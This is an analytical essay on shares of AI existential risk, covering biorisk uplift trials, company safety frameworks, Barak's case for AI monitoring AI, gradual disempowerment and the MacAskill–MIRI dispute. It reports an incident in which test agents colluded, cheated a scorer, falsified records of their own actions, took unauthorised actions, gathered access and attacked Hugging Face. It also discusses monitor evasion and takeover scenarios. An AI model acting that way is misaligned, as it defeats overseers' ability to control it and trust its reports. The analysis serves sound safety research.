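Sceptics interpret the same record differently. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine that having the skill doesn't necessarily make someone want to use such a weapon. This is good evidence that trained biologists seldom become mass murderers, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if non-biologists gained the same ability,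 which is what Amodei fears.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would carry out a biological attack even if AI made them able to. An attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most of them might also lack the patience for months of work. He replies that some ideological terrorists do plan for a long time, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did, and that one successful attack would be enough. He would bet against an immediate attack once AI makes one widely possible, but he sees a serious risk when there are millions of potential attackers over several years.

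Biology worries Amodei by far the most because diseases spread on their own, while defending against them requires governments to quickly detect an outbreak and organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He hopes for progress on early detection, air purification and faster vaccines, but expects prevention to remain the main protection for now. AI-led cyberattacks are already happening, some of them for state espionage, but they are much less likely to kill as many people, and he thinks investment in defence might keep up with them.

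### Experiments with novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps unskilled people comes from the first randomised trial to test this in a real laboratory, run by the nonprofit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the developers' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the people who judged success didn't know who had used AI.

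Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. So few succeeded that the size of any effect is very uncertain. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

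These results are less alarming than those Amodei reports from Anthropic's own tests. He says the tests showed that models of the same period might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. The findings may not conflict, because the trial and Anthropic's tests may have measured different abilities. Hong and colleagues note that most published studies with human participants had tested planning and finding information rather than laboratory work.

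AI helps novices much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

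The sample was small, some participants already had experience of testing AI models, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. A large multiple can also start from a low base. On a well-known test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and experts 22, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, so the novices were apparently not making full use of them.

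One explanation for the difference between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If that is right, better models would still be of limited use to a beginner. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reviewing Active Site participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. The 2026 models they examined no longer made several of the most serious mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

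Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that later trials could find a larger effect. That is reasonable, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Active Site's findings are weak evidence about the models people use now, though they are good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists.

### A small share of existential risk

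Someone can believe all of this and still attribute only a small part of existential risk to misuse. Amodei fears an attack that kills millions of people or more. That would be among the worst events in history, but humanity would survive it. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach practically everyone, including people in remote places and people who had isolated themselves, and treatment and natural resistance would have to save too few of them for humanity to continue. Civilisation would be lost permanently only if the survivors failed to rebuild over many generations. A hostile AI that had taken over could keep hunting survivors or prevent them from rebuilding, which a disease can't do deliberately.

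The chance of a major attack could therefore be high while the existential risk from it stays low. If there were 50 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If one successful attack in a hundred led to permanent ruin, the existential risk would be about 0.4 per cent. If the risk of takeover were 20 per cent, these attacks would account for about 2 per cent of the combined risk.

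The same calculation is also the best reply to people who dismiss misuse. If AI doubled each attacker's chance of success to 2 per cent, the probability of at least one success would rise to 64 per cent, so even modest help matters when many people try. The attempts would not really be independent, because governments would react to the first few, though perhaps too late. If one success in ten led to permanent ruin, instead of one in a hundred, the original 39 per cent chance of at least one success would imply an existential risk of 3.9 per cent, about a sixth of the total. Nobody has measured the fraction of successes that would lead to permanent ruin, and the risk estimate depends on it more than on the novices' laboratory results.

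"Mirror life", meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things, could make the fraction much higher. A group of scientists warned about it in 2024. Amodei explains that existing life might be unable to break such organisms down, so they could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. The scientists thought mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades. Amodei suspects AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time, although he acknowledges substantial uncertainty about both the science and the danger.

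Openly released models make the risk harder to control. A company can add filters to a model that runs on its own computers and improve them after an attack, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the model. Transformer reports that most specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules are open and have no such protections. These tools are difficult for beginners to use, but researchers expect chatbots to start operating them for users. Amodei also fears that companies with filters will be tempted to remove them to save money, because no law requires them. If some capable models always lack protection, stricter rules at the leading companies would mainly delay the danger, which could still help if governments used the time to build better defences against disease.

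An attack could also cause a permanent catastrophe indirectly. Amodei worries that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. A forecaster would probably count that outcome as a power grab or extreme power concentration, even though a terrorist started it. The published share of risk assigned to misuse would then understate the value of preventing the attack.

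Few moderates estimate the risk from misuse separately. Christiano grouped terrorism with war and other causes, though the commenter who replied to him put misuse at about 7 per cent. Multiplying the 2021 survey's median share for misuse by its median total gives an existential risk from misuse of roughly 1 per cent. The Delphi study's estimate of 18 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is far higher, partly because it includes much smaller disasters.

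### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

Misuse is much more prominent in the rules AI companies set for themselves. Most of these rules name a dangerous ability and state what the company must do once a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite of the company's framework, calls such rules "if-then" commitments and uses dangerous biological knowledge as its example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

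This choice depends largely on which risks a company can test for, and has little to do with shares of existential risk. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological misuse fits well, because a company can test a model's knowledge of virology before releasing it and compare beginners who use it with beginners who don't. A permanent dictatorship would be severe and impossible to remedy, but no test of a model can measure how likely one is, and slow structural failure is even harder to test for.

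Even the measurable risks have become harder to judge. According to the Hindustan Times, all three leading developers strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. In August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber ability in its Astra model, and in September it classed the model at that level. Companies often take precautions before they have proof, so stricter safeguards do not by themselves show that a model would enable a successful attack.

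The frameworks also cover AI takeover, though less directly. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it could make AI harder for people to control. Anthropic has thresholds for AI that can do AI research. If a model crossed one of these, the policy in force in February 2026 required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The company decided that month that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of this.

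A model that is very good at breaking into computers could help a criminal, and it could also use the same skill to escape its developer's control. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online summary, explains that a high cyber rating requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and probably safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI.

Power grabs are much less visible and are not among OpenAI's three tracked categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to weapons and cyberattacks, but its summary of the main risks doesn't mention power grabs. Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy describes thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for power grabs, although this record may omit parts of the policy that haven't changed. Google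 DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, which is not the company's formal framework, doesn't classify a coup as misuse if the developer itself intends it.

A threshold for power grabs would be difficult to write in the usual form, because the frameworks measure what a model can do, while the danger of a coup depends mostly on whose instructions the model follows and who can use it without supervision. The company would also be policing its own leaders. If Amodei is right that the seizure of power deserves substantially more worry than destruction by small groups, the most detailed company rules cover the lesser of the two dangers.

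Amodei suggests that AI companies could publicly promise not to privately build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance is enough and wants outsiders to closely watch these companies and their ties to government.

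## Boaz Barak's 2026 essay and catastrophe without a single cause

Amodei's essay has no heading for structural failure, but Boaz Barak thinks something like it is the most likely way for the arrival of AGI to go badly. Barak is a computer science professor at Harvard and works on OpenAI's alignment team. He published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on his blog, Windows on Theory, on 13 July 2026, noting that he speaks for neither employer. He asks readers to imagine that within about a decade AI has turned out very badly for the United States or for humanity, and sorts the possible reasons into five overlapping families. Four are catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, the concentration of power in a few hands, and a geopolitical shift that lets authoritarian countries dominate democratic ones. He calls the fifth a "hot mess", in which many things go wrong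 together and nobody can point to a single event or cause.

If the transition goes badly, Barak guesses that the failure will be messy, with no single cause. He thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, but gives no probabilities.

Barak's sample story begins with job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public anger slows the construction of data centres, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most profitable clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models. The most capable AI is then used only inside the companies and for national security, and rumours spread about what it can do. China stops releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and it strikes first.

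Clarke and colleagues would have counted this as war in their 2021 survey. Barak puts it elsewhere for a reason close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that analysts look only at the last step in the causal chain, and like them, he uses the First World War as his example.

Barak's question is broad, which probably gives the hot mess a larger share of the risk. Ordinary troubles can add up to a terrible decade for one country in many ways, but far fewer of those ways would permanently ruin humanity's future. Someone who counted only existential catastrophes could accept his whole account and still give takeover the largest share.

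### Bounded misalignment

Barak considers two stories about AI takeover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single AI that hides its aims, escapes and outwits everyone. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each AI system helps build the next, until a badly misaligned one deliberately makes its successor worse. Barak finds the second story much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. He can't rule it out, but he thinks the experience of the last few years makes it less likely, and he expects to see warning signs first.

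His main reason is that the misalignment of current models seems to be "bounded". Models sometimes act dishonestly, cheat and disobey instructions, but their failures usually relate to the task. A model asked to do X might satisfy a narrow reading of X, or pursue X so eagerly that it breaks rules the user obviously wanted it to keep. It doesn't pretend to do X while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. Barak doubts that this is because models can't plan, citing an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary.

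If misalignment is bounded, people can use AI to monitor AI. In undated online comments, Barak writes that a professor would be foolish to let one twin supervise the other's exam, yet companies regularly have one copy of a model check another. He thinks this works because each copy does the job it is given, whether that is performing a task or reporting on it. Adding monitors then adds protection. If each monitor misses 30 per cent of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, the chance that five monitors all miss the same action is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If the copies shared a hidden agenda, monitors would provide no protection, however many there were.

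Copies of a model might also make the same honest mistakes. If 5 per cent of bad actions looked harmless to every copy, five monitors together would still miss slightly more than 5 per cent. Barak suggests giving the monitors different prompts, but this would help only if the mistakes depended on the prompt.

Barak names two developments that would undermine this kind of monitoring. One is behaviour that makes sense only if a model has lasting goals of its own, which stay the same whether it is doing a task or checking another model's work. Such behaviour would refute the claim that misalignment is bounded. The other is a decision to deploy AI as one entity that knows everything and talks to everyone, instead of as many agents that each see a small part. He thinks companies should avoid deploying it as a single entity.

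Some people argue that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. In response, Barak proposes monitoring models throughout training, so that developers catch the first attempts before models become good at hiding them. This works only if models start scheming before they can do it well.

Barak does not think bounded misalignment is safe either. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and he expects misalignment to grow or shrink in the process because it is unlikely to stay exactly level. Over 20 generations, misalignment would fall to about an eighth of its original level if each generation were 10 per cent less misaligned than the last, or rise to nearly seven times that level if each were 10 per cent more misaligned. Barak is optimistic that companies can make misalignment shrink by investing enough in existing methods, but he says this remains to be seen.

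### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Three days after the essay came out, the public learned that someone had attacked Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents were involved. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents it meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research also investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

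Much of this fits Barak's account. The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They soon found a way to cheat but wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes this as a perfect example of AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

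OpenAI's AI monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on these tests. When OpenAI later ran them on the records, they flagged the activity. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Barak would predict this result, although OpenAI was testing its own monitors and had improved them with hindsight.

Other findings fit less well with Barak's claim that models basically do the task they have been given, because the agents drifted a long way from theirs. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting information and access for the group. Some risked failing their own tests so that the others could learn something. One recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission.

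However, they don't meet his own standard for refuting it. The agents picked up the group's goals during the tests, and neither investigation established that the models would keep those goals in another role, such as monitoring. Some agents also refused to take part. But the attack does weaken the argument about twins, because copies with different tasks cooperated on a large scale. They all faced the same kind of test, though, so they had more reason to help one another than a monitor would have to help the agent it was watching. By pooling what they knew, the agents also created part of the shared context that Barak had warned companies not to build, without anyone at OpenAI deciding to.

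The investigation provides some evidence about using AI to check AI. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and little time, so they relied heavily on AI to read them, mostly a model that had played a small part in the attack. Readers of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed to a footnote about one agent's plainly malicious and deceptive act. The AI analyst that wrote it up didn't make clear how bad it was, and a second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no sign that either analyst did this on purpose. It looks more like a shared blind spot than collusion, but one reader objected that this way of investigating would fail completely if the models were scheming together.

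Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives a much more alarming interpretation of the incident than her joint report with Wijk and Greenblatt. She writes that it feels more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions to try to fool the automatic scorer. Human investigators rely on the same records. Cotra fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of it within six months.

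Her "more than halfway" is an impression of the trend rather than a probability, and the tests were unusual. OpenAI found that giving its models ChatGPT's setup and instructions could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. But Barak expected warning signs on the way to a takeover, and Cotra thinks this was one. She isn't sure there will be another as clear, because future agents might hide better and companies might cover up the problem.

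In his comments, which don't mention the Hugging Face attack by name, Barak accepts that misalignment incidents happen. He agrees with METR that detecting them is a good sign, and says that monitors remain reliable because there is no widespread collusion. That is a fair reply to people who treat every incident as proof of scheming, but monitors are useful only if people act on what they report. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' communication in May, but the leaders who dealt with the first security problems in early July didn't understand its significance.

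Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company and rejects talk of AI intentions. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Both may be right, because OpenAI's own account includes training that reinforced similar cheating, tasks that were probably impossible, missing monitors and poor communication among staff. The incident was a small-scale failure with several causes, which supports Barak's view of how disasters happen more than it supports his confidence in monitoring.

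### Control, distribution and oversight

Barak thinks a measure against one kind of disaster can make another more likely, and he describes the choice as one between control and distribution. People worried about misuse have reason to favour control, which means restricting who can use the best AI, read about the research behind it or download models. People worried about concentrated power have reason to favour distribution, which means giving many people access and making governments and AI companies more transparent. Barak wants some restrictions, but only narrow ones aimed at specific, measurable risks.

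For cybersecurity, Barak considers distributing AI at least as important as controlling it, because he expects it to eventually help defenders more than attackers. If writing code costs almost nothing, developers no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs, and a small hospital could have AI install its updates and monitor its network overnight. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he thinks refusals by the leading models mainly delay the threat.

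Barak is particularly worried about concentrated power, and doubts that giving AI a good character would prevent it. Like Greenblatt, he expects powerful users to get around a model's ethical constraints, since armed forces will want systems that follow clear rules. A model in a classified setting also can't talk to neighbours or read the news, as a person could after work, so it might help with a power grab without detecting it. He would not want an AI to leak state secrets even for a good cause, because he thinks neither a machine nor the company that designed it should make that decision.

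Barak would rely on oversight instead. Legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens would use their own strong AI to check what the government does. An AI monitor could read secret files that no outsider may see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards, and officials couldn't hide wrongdoing from it among thousands of documents.

This plan also depends on misalignment being bounded. If AI monitors colluded with the systems they watched, they would fail as a safeguard against power grabs as well as against takeover. The plan also requires the people in power to allow the monitoring. Barak notes that legislatures and courts, the institutions he would most like to strengthen, have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI.

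Barak has mixed feelings about a pause in AI development. He thinks the best argument for one is that safety research could catch up. He is less convinced that society would use the time to adapt, since governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow on climate change. A pause might reduce racing between companies, or it might make them compete harder for customers before development resumed.

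Enforcement could also be difficult. Safety research can look much like research to make AI more capable, and a developer might disguise the training of a model as ordinary use. Very intrusive inspections could concentrate power, and a pause might protect today's leading companies from competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested a bomb. Barak still wants research on verification and would keep a verified pause as an option. He was pleasantly surprised that an AI Futures Project plan for a slowdown included open research and wide access to AI.

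Barak defends the wide release of AI models, and he has an interest in it because he works at OpenAI. But his argument doesn't depend on his job. He says that if a model isn't safe enough for the public, it is hard to see why it would be safe enough to train its successor or serve the military, where failures are less visible.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, treats structural failure as a main route to existential catastrophe and describes its mechanism more precisely than Barak does. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Once AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper without serving human interests.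 People can still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices have less influence.

The losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers have more money to influence governments and the media, and a public that gets its ideas from AI is less likely to demand new rules. Governments funded by AI companies, which Hadshar also worries about, have less reason to help people resist. People could permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI planning a takeover or any dictator seizing power.

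Unlike a hot mess, this needs no panic or war. The economy might grow steadily throughout, and many people might enjoy it. Barak mentions the danger of a permanent underclass but doesn't think it could last in a democracy, because voters who suffered would force the government to act. In his online comments he adds that democratic leaders can get away with unpopular decisions until people feel the effects in their daily lives, and that people can choose to keep an economy centred on what humans value. Kulveit and colleagues would question how free that choice is if a company or country that kept humans in charge lost to rivals that didn't.

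The strongest reply to the paper is that people would have excellent AI advisers. If these were reasonably honest, owners would know what their companies were doing and politicians would know when a policy was failing. Humans would still legally own the machines and hold public office, so they could change course once the results were obviously bad. If the AI systems were not honest enough for this, the problem would be misalignment, and the natural remedy would be technical safety work. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a separate danger only if AI is reliable enough to run society and people still can't use it to protect themselves.

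That combination is possible, because knowing about a problem doesn't help much if anyone who acts alone to fix it loses out. AI companies race one another although some of their leaders believe the race is dangerous, and governments have not solved climate change despite decades of good advice. People might also come to like their AI systems so much that they no longer see a problem, especially if those systems shaped their tastes. The reply does show that the outcome is far from automatic, and whether it deserves a large share of the risk depends on how badly people would coordinate with much better advice than they have now.

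### What a catch-all category can explain

Barak describes the hot mess as both "none of the above" and "all of the above", which are different claims. "None of the above" is a leftover category, meaning only that the list is incomplete. Any honest forecaster will give it some probability, as respondents to the 2021 survey did with "other".

"All of the above" is the claim that several problems, none of them catastrophic alone, could be catastrophic together. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano similarly expected his two kinds of AI failure to interact with each other and with the instability that rapid progress brings, but he didn't treat the interaction as a separate kind of catastrophe.

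A detailed story is poor evidence for the claim. A story with six steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, has a probability of about 1.6 per cent. The category can still be likely if there are dozens of such stories, but then its probability depends on how fragile the world is in general, which can't be judged from any single story.

The claim affects how to divide the risk. Suppose that four troubles, such as mass unemployment and an arms race, each have an independent 50 per cent chance of happening, and that catastrophe follows if at least three of them do. The probability of catastrophe is then 5/16, or about 31 per cent. Preventing any one of the troubles would reduce it to 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, a fall of nearly 19 points. If we credited each trouble with the risk that preventing it would remove, the four would add up to 75 points, more than twice the actual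 risk. In a world like this, there is no single right way to assign each cause a share of the risk, and work on one cause can be very valuable even if that cause could never produce a catastrophe alone.

Gradual disempowerment is easier to test than a hot mess, because people can watch whether governments respond less to citizens as taxes on labour shrink, or whether companies remove humans from important decisions. It is hard to say what would count against the hot mess theory, because historians can find many causes for almost any disaster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a change in one person would have made the danger much smaller, which would at least exclude some cases. Barak doesn't apply a test like this, so his category could include takeovers that began with bad luck and coups that began with an economic crisis.

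Technical safety is the first measure Barak recommends, because governments need AI they can trust for oversight, and fewer accidents would mean less panic. He doesn't use the category of catastrophe without a single cause to argue against work on misalignment.

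## Will MacAskill's 2025 dispute with MIRI over near-certain AI takeover

Barak thinks a takeover by misaligned AI is possible but expects something messier. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case for near-certain doom to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, posted a short, critical review on Twitter. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill responded by setting out his own view of the risk. MacAskill works at Forethought with Davidson and Hadshar, so his worry about human power grabs isn't independent of theirs.

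### The book's argument and the treaty

Training adjusts a vast number of an AI system's internal numbers until the system performs well, and nobody writes its aims in by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a superintelligence would have strange aims that nobody chose. Collier summarises the next step in *More Was Possible*, a critical review of their book: keeping people alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve such aims, so the AI would kill everyone without malice.

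Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity would get only one real attempt at alignment, because tests on a system too weak to take over can't establish how it will behave once it is strong enough. Bensinger compares this to a general who receives one new soldier a day. However slowly his army grows, a coup eventually becomes possible, and his good conduct before that day is poor evidence of what he will do afterward.

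They conclude that frontier AI development should stop. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the book's online supplement, shows what an international ban might look like, though it admits that it wasn't written by policymakers or experts in international law. It distinguishes laws that would be easier to pass now from laws that would address the core problem, and MIRI has much more to say about the second kind.

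In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in a conference paper with the same title, say the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

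On this view, it hardly matters whether a dictator or a democracy builds superintelligence, because nobody would control it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement applies the warning to anyone, anywhere, who builds superhuman AI with present methods. However, it calls catastrophe only "the most likely outcome", a weaker claim than the book's title.

Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at MIRI think the other dangers are real too. The governance team lists misuse and war alongside extinction, and Bensinger doubts that the people who built superintelligence would use its power wisely. But a ban that worked would address all of these dangers at once, so MIRI has little need to divide the risk among them.

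### MacAskill's "kitchen sink"

MacAskill calls the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", and suggests a range of 1 to 40 per cent. His own estimate is between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the definition. He recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and governance measures that each help a little. Some of them would slow the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

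He adds that humanity faces other challenges on the same scale, including coups and the concentration of power, and that measures against AI takeover should ideally not make these worse. His main example of a measure that would is intense centralisation of AI development. A government might force all advanced AI into one closely guarded project for safety, which would give whoever ran it the exclusive access that Davidson fears. Like Greenblatt and Shlegeris, MacAskill also expects people to ruin much of the future's value even if alignment succeeds.

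Part of his optimism comes from how fast he expects AI to improve itself. His best guess is that automated research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, though he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger explosion. He thinks this may explain much of why he is more optimistic than Carl Shulman, who has long studied the risks of advanced AI. It can't explain why he is more optimistic than Greenblatt, whose median guess for the speed-up is about the same but who puts the chance of takeover at 35 to 40 per cent.

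MacAskill believes that Shulman, Christiano, Greenblatt and Shlegeris share his broad picture but are less optimistic than he is. Christiano's 22 per cent and Greenblatt's figures fall within his range. Shlegeris confirmed part of this in a conversation with Bensinger. He said he was less optimistic than MacAskill but leaned the same way in his criticisms of the book, and that they both reject its central claim that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. That conversation came before MacAskill's summary and didn't cover coups. Shlegeris expressed his concern about who holds power on his podcast with Greenblatt.

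Bensinger had badly misread MacAskill's original review. MacAskill called the risk of misaligned takeover "enormously important", and Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of describing a chance of one in 10,000. Shlegeris guessed that MacAskill meant about 5 per cent, 500 times as high.

### Why the same fear of a coup can count for 1 point or 16

Someone who is nearly certain of AI takeover can worry about would-be dictators as much as a moderate does and still attribute almost none of the total risk to them. Suppose both put the chance of a human power grab at 20 per cent if AI does not take over. For the person who puts takeover at 95 per cent, a power grab can happen only in the remaining 5 per cent of cases, so it adds 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percentage point, to the total risk. For a moderate who puts takeover at 20 per cent, it adds 0.80 × 0.20, or 16 points.

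This calculation assumes that AI takeover, if it happens at all, comes before any power grab. But someone might seize a government with AI that is too weak to take over by itself. Suppose instead that the power grab comes first, with the same 20 per cent chance, and that the new ruler then prevents any AI takeover. Takeover can now happen only in the other 80 per cent of cases:

| What comes first | Chance of takeover if nothing pre-empts it | Points for takeover | Points for power grab | Takeover's share |
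|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 95% | 95 | 1 | 99% |
| AI takeover | 20% | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| Power grab | 95% | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| Power grab | 20% | 16 | 20 | 44% |

The order changes the shares a good deal but leaves the total risk at 96 per cent for the pessimist and 36 per cent for the moderate. It also doesn't change how much preventing power grabs would reduce the total. For the pessimist, preventing all of them lowers the total by 1 point, since AI would take over in most of the futures that the dictators would otherwise have ruled. For the moderate, it lowers the total by 16 points. Preventing every AI takeover would also lower the moderate's total by 16 points, so the two problems are equally large in this example even when takeover's share of the risk is 56 per cent.

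A successful plotter might also build superintelligence later and lose control of it. If that happened in 95 per cent of cases, 19 of the 20 percentage points the pessimist gives to power grabs would move to AI takeover, returning takeover's share to 99 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares's lack of interest in who wins therefore makes sense if every ruler would eventually build superintelligence, but less sense if some would seize power with weaker AI and then stop developing it.

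The table counts a dictatorship and an AI takeover as equally bad, but someone who expects takeover to kill everyone could reasonably prefer a dictatorship whose ruler did stop. This makes MacAskill's fear about centralisation easier to understand, because people who believe the alternative is almost certain death have good reason to accept a great deal of concentrated power.

### From 5 per cent to 77

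The probability of takeover therefore determines most of the division, and the two sides are very far apart on it. Their reasons are clearest in an older exchange. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for takeover by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

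- People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power: 65 per cent.
- They have strong incentives to build it: 80 per cent.
- Making such systems safe is much harder than making ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 per cent.
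- This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 per cent.
- The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called the figure unstable. Low and high guesses for the steps gave results from 1 to 40 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so the risk of a power grab would be additional.

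He also gave a version with three steps, and Soares put his own numbers on it in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| AI of this kind is possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems in use disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | about 77% |

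The first step matters least. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for that step with Soares's would raise Carlsmith's total to 6 per cent. Replacing only the second would raise it to 12 per cent, and replacing only the third would raise it to 22 per cent. AI has advanced so fast since 2021 that the first step now looks much more likely, but treating it as certain would raise Carlsmith's original total only to 7 per cent, compared with Soares's 90 per cent. Lawfare's review of the book likewise lists how hard alignment is and whether a takeover would succeed as two of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle. The third is what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

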